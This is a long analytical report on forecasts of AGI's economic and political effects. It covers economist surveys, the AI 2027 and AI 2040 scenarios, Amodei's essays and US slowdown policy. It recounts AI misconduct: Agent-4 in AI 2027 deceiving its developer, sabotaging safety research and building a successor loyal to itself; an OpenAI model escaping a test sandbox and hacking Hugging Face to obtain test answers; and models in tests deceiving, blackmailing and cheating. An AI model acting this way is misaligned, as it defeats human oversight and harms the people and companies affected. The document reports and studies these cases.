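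Owning a house would offer little protection, because an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips or robots. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how for workers who lack them. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. It would have to be worldwide because owners could otherwise move their capital elsewhere.

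The rise in capital's share of income follows almost directly from full automation. Extreme inequality also depends on who owns the capital, and governments could tax it or give citizens a stake. The process would take time. Workers still receive 45% of income in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, so in the first five years losing a job would probably hurt more people than the slow concentration of wealth.

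### What economists forecast

Most economists forecast much smaller changes than those in the models. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the United States (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

They described three levels of AI ability for 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. With moderate progress, it can do almost any five-day freelance programming job. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory, which is more than strong AGI requires. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate 47% and rapid 14%.

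The table gives each group's median forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth in 2045–2049 after rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
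| Participation in 2050, all things considered | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050 after rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

If AI progress is slow, economists expect labour force participation to fall to 59.2% in 2050, mostly because the population is ageing. Rapid progress would lower it by another 4.2 percentage points, to 55%, or more than 10 million fewer workers. If 6% of that labour force were unemployed, about 52% of adults would have jobs. The Metaculus forecast for employment five years after AGI is far lower, at 39.7% of adults.

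Economists also expect growth of only 3.3% a year in 2025–2029 in the rapid scenario, but this is weak evidence about the economy after AGI, because the scenario doesn't require the AI to exist until the end of 2030. The forecast for the late 2040s is better evidence, because companies would have had 15 years to adopt machines that beat people at most tasks. The median economist still expects growth of 3.5% then, about the US rate in the 1990s.

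In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists explain that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mention trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but less convincing reasons to expect slow growth in the late 2040s. AI that could do most work could also build power plants and reorganise companies, which none of the earlier technologies could do.

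The economists were also much less certain than the medians alone would suggest. If AI progresses rapidly, the typical economist's range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%. Combining all the economists' probabilities gives about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force by 2050. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AGI's arrival would resolve only part of the disagreement. Few economists took part, and they were on average younger and more European than those invited, though correcting for experience and region made little difference.

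### Electricity, factories and robots

In the first years after strong AGI, growth would depend on how fast people could build things. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). That is about twice the 485 terawatt-hours they used in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). AI facilities account for around three quarters of the increase.

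How much work this electricity could support depends on how efficient the AI is. Suppose one AI worker needs a steady 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The extra electricity for AI could then run about 29 million of them day and night. Since each would work about four times as many hours as a full-time human worker, they could replace over 100 million office workers. If each needed ten times as much power, there would be only 3 million, doing the work of about 12 million people. Electricity could therefore limit AI severely or hardly at all, and more efficient software could ease a severe limit without new power stations.

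More money would not quickly remove the other obstacles. The agency's outlook lists delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and the factories that package chips. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than their grids can supply, and some will never open. AI could design a substation in minutes, but someone would still have to get permission for it, manufacture the transformers and string the cables. The shortage of chips that may slow AI research would also limit how many AI workers companies could run.

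Robots would arrive with a similar delay, which matters most in the models with explosive growth, since the last tasks to automate are largely physical. Suppose factories make 100,000 capable robots in the first year after strong AGI and double production every year. After five years there would be 3.1 million, compared with roughly 120 million Americans who work outside the core white-collar industries. If production quadrupled every year instead, there would be 34 million. Car and electronics factories could switch to making robots, and AI could help run them, but every new production line would need motors, batteries, sensors and machine tools from suppliers that would also have to expand. Until there are enough robots to do this building, the work would require many electricians, machinists and construction workers, whose pay would probably rise.

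## Three written pictures of the first years after AGI

Economic models of AGI cover growth and wages but leave out armies, elections and who controls the AI. Three detailed written accounts try to cover these too. The AI Futures Project has published two scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which AI goes from expert level to superintelligence within months unless governments prevent it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to be something like a country of geniuses, with progress still limited by how long experiments take. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people in charge throughout.

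### *AI 2027* after AI takes over research

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

In March 2027 OpenBrain's model Agent-3 takes over coding. The company runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because experiments need chips and Agent-3 is not yet good at choosing which experiments to run. About half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, so the overall pace roughly doubles. METR puts the speedup from AI at Anthropic this autumn at about 1.7 times, which is not far below that, although people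 still run the research there.

Agent-4 follows in September, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, and they make a year's progress in algorithms every week. Life outside the company changes far less. By October AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point.

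In the authors' scenario, AI takes one year to go from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating people at everything. They thought this progress could plausibly be five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

Agent-4's training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest, so its goals are to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. It plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. OpenBrain's safety team becomes suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety research, as though the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, and the government sets up a committee with OpenBrain's leaders to decide whether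 to keep using Agent-4.

### Two endings

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would reverse the decision.

| | "Race" ending | "Slowdown" ending |
|---|---|---|
| After the vote | OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 | OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, then shuts it down |
| Next model | Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4 | Safer-1, which is weaker but reasons in readable English |
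| Superintelligence | November 2027 in AI research, mid-2028 in every field | April 2028 |
| China and the United States | Their AIs arrange a sham peace in 2029 and merge | Their AIs negotiate a treaty in July 2028 |
| Work by the end of 2029 | Nearly all human work is obsolete, and people live on a generous basic income | People live on a basic income or do makeshift government jobs |
| 2030 | The merged AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | A bloodless coup in China, then a world government under American control |

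Superintelligence arrives at about the same time in both endings, so the slowdown delays OpenBrain by only a few months. The endings differ because people discover the AI's goals in the slowdown ending. The safety team questions copies of Agent-4 that can no longer communicate with each other and gets contradictory answers. OpenBrain then builds models whose reasoning people can read and uses them to develop a training method that works.

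Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend the slowdown ending. In it, ten to twenty executives and officials control the superintelligence, and some of them have fantasised about taking over the world. Strong AGI is followed by superintelligence after only two months. Safer-3, which beats top experts at nearly every mental task, appears in February 2028, and by April Safer-4 is vastly smarter than any human.

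The pace of manufacturing is one of the least convincing parts of AI 2027. In the race ending, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. AI 2027 argues that converting a tenth of America's car factories would be enough to make about 100,000 a month, and that a superintelligence could direct every worker by phone and follow up with every supplier at once. Such coordination would remove many delays caused by poor organisation, but new machine tools and mines would still take time to build.

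The scenario also depends on one company having a clear lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a version in which two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, written because several companies were by then competing for the lead. A company with a one-month lead could lose it by pausing for five weeks, which would make a vote to slow down much harder to win.

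### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project published its second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived two months after TED-AI, the group's version of strong AGI, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*. The gap is also two months in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

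Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the agreement works:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use. The group estimates that they would find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect.
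4. In the early 2030s companies train stronger models under a shared limit, which both governments raise at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of top human experts and set huge numbers of these AIs to work on making superintelligence safe.

In *AI 2040 transparency plan*, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. When it resumes, companies have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private.

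Each country also needs a way to punish the other for cheating. China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each side would destroy its chips rather than let its rival's forces seize them, and the race would resume with about as much computing power as before. Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress the group uses, calls the new data centres "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed and the chips survived, AI research would go much faster than without a deal.

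Even with the delay, people's lives change quickly. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes an economy growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33, after which governments limit growth to one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend grows 64-fold in those two years, while an economy that doubles every year only quadruples. Most of the increase must therefore come from a growing share of the economy going to the dividend or from how Kokotajlo's group adjusts for falling prices, so the $1.6 million is a poor guide to what people could buy.

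Around 2040, once satisfied that the AIs are safe, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. People still make everyday policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch missiles during a coup.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even then. The chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe is therefore between 4% and 17%. SmarterX lists the scenario's four other options: a coalition against China, spending America's lead on safety, a race with few rules, and a worldwide shutdown. Kokotajlo's group prefers its plan to a shutdown because it expects any treaty to fail eventually and wants to use the time before then to solve the safety problem. It also estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade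 to become dangerous.

The plan is weaker on politics than on chip counting. One commenter on the group's announcement asks why a government that had come to fear superintelligence would leave it to private companies instead of taking them over. The scenario assumes that America makes wise choices, so it does little to help predict whether America will. The plan is more useful as an answer to people who say that nobody could enforce such a treaty.

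### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats his 2024 description of "powerful AI". Such an AI would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, much like TED-AI, and could work alone for weeks. It would have no body but could operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

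His 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, explains why such a country would not transform the world immediately. Cells and animals take time to grow. Some data do not exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits keep people from using inventions that already work. Intelligence can get around some of these obstacles, but only over time.

Amodei nevertheless expected AI to speed up biology about tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Losey (2024) notes in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* that the hoped-for results include cures for depression and post-traumatic stress. Amodei argued that a few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology, and that people could have made many of them earlier. For instance, biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25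 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

A tenfold speed-up is modest for millions of geniuses thinking up to 100 times as fast as people, so Amodei is already allowing for a lot of waiting. It is still ambitious for medicine, where a ten-year project would have to take one year, including laboratory work and trials. Amodei argues that trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, and that trials of a very effective one show quickly that it works, as they did for the Covid vaccines. This argument is good for infections and many cancers but weaker for ageing or dementia, where even an excellent drug may take years to show a benefit.

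*The Adolescence of Technology* covers the dangers. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared in about 2027 and could take ten actions for every one of ours. He gives five answers:

- The AIs might have hostile aims of their own.
- Terrorists might use them to cause destruction.
- A dictator or a rogue company might use them to seize power.
- They might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth even if they were peaceful.
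- The speed of change might itself be destabilising.

On the first danger, Amodei rejects both the view that AI will simply obey and the view that it will inevitably seek power. Models in tests have already deceived people, blackmailed them and cheated, but he thinks predictions that disaster is certain rest on neat theories that often fail when researchers train real models. He calls the odds of a good outcome "good" if people act decisively. On the third danger, i-SCOOP's *The adolescency of technology* reports his fear that an authoritarian government with the first powerful AI could impose a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

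Amodei gives no separate date for superintelligence. He wrote in January that powerful AI could be one to two years away, and that AI might be able to build its successor on its own within about the same period. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. In a February interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years and about even odds of one within one to three years.

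He also told Patel that adoption would be faster than for any earlier technology but not instant, since even keen companies have to pass legal and security checks and retrain their staff. For that reason, Anthropic could not buy chips as though its revenue were certain to keep growing tenfold a year. If the growth came a year late, the company could go bankrupt. This is better evidence of what he believes than his essays, because it shows him limiting how much the company stakes on his forecast.

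i-SCOOP reports two economic predictions, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that the economy could eventually grow by 10–20% a year. Growth that fast would be close to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. So far, the fall in young people's employment that the Stanford economists found is much smaller than half.

One of Amodei's warnings has proved more accurate. In a later post in 2026, he points to Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find security flaws made cyberattacks a practical concern for banks and governments. He thinks biological dangers may follow soon, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may come soon after.

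### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, and are expanding it into a book.

They divide technological change into three stages. Narayanan, in slides that share the essay's title, illustrates invention with language models, product development with AI code editors, and early adoption with people making their own simple apps. After that, people and organisations still have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine.

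The stages move at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in areas where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. Hospitals and courts need evidence that a system works in their own conditions and must settle who is responsible when it fails. A high score on the bar exam does little to help with either, because practicing law differs from answering exam questions.

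As AI takes over tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time telling it what to do and checking the results. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, after which many workers stopped doing heavy labour and started operating machines. *Here's why we need to start thinking of AI as "normal"* describes directing and checking AI as a new category of human work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AGI is a useful milestone. In the subtitle of *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, they write that no level of capability "will lead to sudden impacts". A nuclear test shows the world that a new weapon exists, but if a company announced AGI, most offices would work the same way the next day. They go further with superintelligence, which they consider "incoherent as usually conceptualized", as quoted in Stephens's post about the essay. They think the important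 question is how much power people give a system, and that companies and regulators can limit that power however clever the system is.

Twenty months later, slow adoption and the lack of mass layoffs mostly support them, but twenty months can hardly test a claim about decades. AI has also reached a quarter of American businesses four years after ChatGPT, which is not obviously slow, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue could not have grown so fast if customers were all waiting decades to adopt it.

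Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the evidence least well inside AI companies. Anthropic took only months to hand Claude about a quarter of its research work. An AI company gets its own new models first, can check code quickly and needs no regulator's approval to use the models for research, so most of the usual delays don't apply. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably treat this as an exception, but it is the most important one for the AI Futures Project, which expects automated research to produce the abilities that change everything else.

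They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction still holds, but barely, since professional forecasters had almost no lead over the best AI systems in this summer's Metaculus contest.

Events in the past year have cast more doubt on their premise about control. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about an OpenAI model that used unknown security flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of the test's answers. Nobody had given the model that power. The incident shows that limits on an AI's access are harder to enforce than to set, though one incident does not show that people will lose control, and better security might have stopped it.

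*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, suggests that the essay stays popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be so, but it isn't evidence for or against the essay. The adoption figures are a better reason to take the essay seriously, and progress inside AI companies is a better reason to doubt it.

### Speed and power

| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* | Amodei | Narayanan and Kapoor |
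|---|---|---|---|---|
| From strong AGI to superintelligence | About two months | About five years, by treaty | No separate date | They reject the idea |
| Who is in charge | The AI itself, or a small committee | Many companies and governments, with AI holding some powers from 2040 | Perhaps whoever builds it first | People, through existing companies and laws |
| Jobs | Nearly all gone by the end of 2029 | 8% of Americans employed by 2036–37 | Many entry-level office jobs go first | People direct and check AI |
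| Science | New medicines arrive every week in 2028 | Cures for many diseases in the 2030s | A century of biology in about a decade | Slow testing and adoption limit the benefits |
| War | An arms race, then a deal between AIs | A treaty backed by threats to chips | One country might dominate the rest | They leave military AI out |
| What would count against it | Automated research barely speeds up progress | Inspectors cannot track the chips | Powerful AI runs for ten years and biology hardly speeds up | Hospitals and courts let AI work unchecked within a few years |

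The disagreements about jobs and science come mostly from different assumptions about speed. Amodei and the AI Futures Project expect similar abilities at similar dates, but he thinks experiments and companies will slow AI down for years, while in their scenario AI soon designs its own factories. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept either date, because they expect the long delays to come after the invention.

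The disagreements about war and government come mostly from different assumptions about power. Agent-4 deceives OpenBrain because of what its training rewarded, and it would have the same aims if progress were ten times slower. The strong AGI stage would then last 20 months instead of two, so the safety team would have more time to catch Agent-4 but could still fail. Amodei worries more than Narayanan and Kapoor do that an early lead would let one government dominate the others. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo similarly argues that a president cannot use nuclear weapons to win arguments at home but could use a superintelligence to end American democracy.

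METR's finding that Anthropic is speeding up is almost no evidence about whether an AI will obey, and the Hugging Face incident, which is evidence about control, is of little use for predicting dates. Readers can therefore expect superintelligence by 2028 or not until 2050, and in either case think that people will control it or that they won't.

Slowing down also protects some things much better than others, and it does not save most jobs. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists mass job loss among the problems that Plan A's slower pace is meant to soften. Yet in Plan A's scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs three or four years before superintelligence arrives. Companies can replace accountants and bricklayers without superintelligence if they have AI as good as a capable person, enough robots, and a few years to put them to work, and in Plan A they have all three. The delay does give governments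 time to set up a dividend before most of the jobs go.

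## Plans by companies and governments for the arrival of AGI

If strong AGI arrived within two years, the United States would rely on voluntary promises from AI companies, a few state laws, chip export limits, and unemployment benefits suited to an ordinary recession. No federal law limits how fast a company may improve its models. The heads of the leading AI companies now say the industry should slow down, but the steps they have taken would delay strong AGI by weeks at most.

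### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They were concerned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has a way to coordinate a slowdown.

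Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

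In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole AI industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that OpenAI's models had recently attacked Hugging Face without instructions. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. He now argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety.

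Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with China. Rivals that agree to slow down could be breaking competition law, so he suggests limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

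President Trump refused, replying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he instead signed a voluntary accord with six executives, including Amodei, Musk and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of these promises limits how fast a company improves its models, so Huang could sign without accepting a slowdown that might reduce his sales. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains.

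Even the promise of access for evaluators has been hard to keep. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that companies have given evaluators some access, but not to everything an employee can see, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would let regulators block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. It would also require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to make future models more capable.

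Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to safety and alignment.

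In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay gains only two or three days because Anthropic's researchers can keep working and the next model will benefit from their discoveries. A waiting period gains more time because it repeatedly keeps the newest model out of the research. The table combines Lifland's estimates with the superintelligence estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

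| Waiting period throughout takeoff | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3½ to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock point out that even the longer wait gains far less than Amodei's extra year or two. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that he should have said 85 rather than 50. The estimates in the table come from versions of one model, however, so they could all be wrong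 in the same way.

Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in an October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so some delay is probably real. The 14-day rule is harder to verify, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts.

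Many dated forecasts are conditional on no slowdown because steps like these could delay the dates. If such a forecast puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in September 2027, a 14-day wait would move the date by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait would move it to November. A coordinated slowdown that gained a year or two would move it to between September 2028 and September 2029.

A slowdown also becomes more likely when AI advances faster. Employees and executives called for one after a summer of rapid progress, and only days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Governments will have more reason to intervene if AI seems about to take over research in 2027 than if it seems to need another decade. A forecaster who assumes a slowdown is equally likely in both cases will probably put too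 much weight on the earliest dates.

### What Congress can do

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to outlaw superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

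The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Strong AGI clearly meets that definition, and a court might decide that some models already on sale do too. The bill would therefore forbid the system whose arrival most forecasters are trying to predict. If Congress narrowed the definition to AI far beyond human ability, companies could still build strong AGI once the pause ended.

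Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress when they unveiled it on 23 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends, it will lapse, and they would have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

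Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) therefore considers a different AI policy unlikely without the president's signature. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Trump recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". He will hold the veto until his term ends in January 2029.

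Congressional committees can summon executives, demand documents and withhold money from agencies without the president's approval. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* But Democrats disagree about whether AI companies should follow technical standards or need something like a bank charter to operate. For now, states such as California and New York will probably set most of the binding rules.

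Public opinion could quickly change the politics of AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. These votes are only weak evidence of support for limits on AI research, because data centres already affect electricity bills.

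### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the US government are already in court in a dispute over who decides what a powerful AI may do for the state. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

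The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

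Who sets the limits on AI's use would matter far more with strong AGI. A company that can change how a model behaves could weaken an army in wartime, and its executives are unelected. But if the government alone sets the limits, the officials who want to use AI for surveillance also decide whether to allow it. Courts and legislators could write rules that bind both companies and the government. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine the limits on the military's use of AI, though any new law would again need Trump's signature or a majority large enough to override his veto.

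### Chips and China

Amodei opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. The United States could therefore probably slow down somewhat without an agreement and stay ahead. A complete two-year halt would be much riskier, because it is longer than either estimate of the lead.

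Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei also wants an agreement, but Lifland reads Amodei's second essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States might be enough to make the risks very small.

Export controls on chips are the main way the United States tries to preserve its lead. Chinese companies had got round them by renting NVIDIA chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November the government has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources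 who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this rented access entirely. Crowell & Moring think Congress may tighten the controls before the end of the year.

The controls give American companies more room to slow down, but they also make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese leaders have reason to be suspicious of a slowdown whose American supporters also want to cut off China's supply of chips. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

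Even so, some people in China's government worry about the same dangers. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay published that month in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports.

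Neither the essay nor the announcement commits China to slowing down. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help after an accident, but a treaty like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A* would also need inspectors and a way to count chips.

### Replacing lost wages

Someone who lost an office job to strong AGI in 2028 would at first depend on unemployment insurance, which usually lasts no more than 26 weeks. It gives people time to find similar work, so it would help little if AI had taken over that work everywhere.

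The federal government also gets most of its money from people who work. Payroll taxes bring in about a third of its revenue, and individual income tax, much of it on wages, brings in about half. This revenue might not fall at first. Even in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, total pay in 2030 is no lower than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is much higher. The government could tax some of that extra capital income to pay for new benefits, and it would have to if total pay began to fall.

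Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 to create a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times. Suppose the tax gave the fund a tenth of companies worth $5 trillion. If the fund paid out 4% each year, each of about 340 million Americans would receive $59 a year. If the shares became 20 times as valuable, the annual payment would rise to nearly $1,200. The fund would therefore pay most if AI became enormously profitable, but would do little for people who lost their jobs before then.

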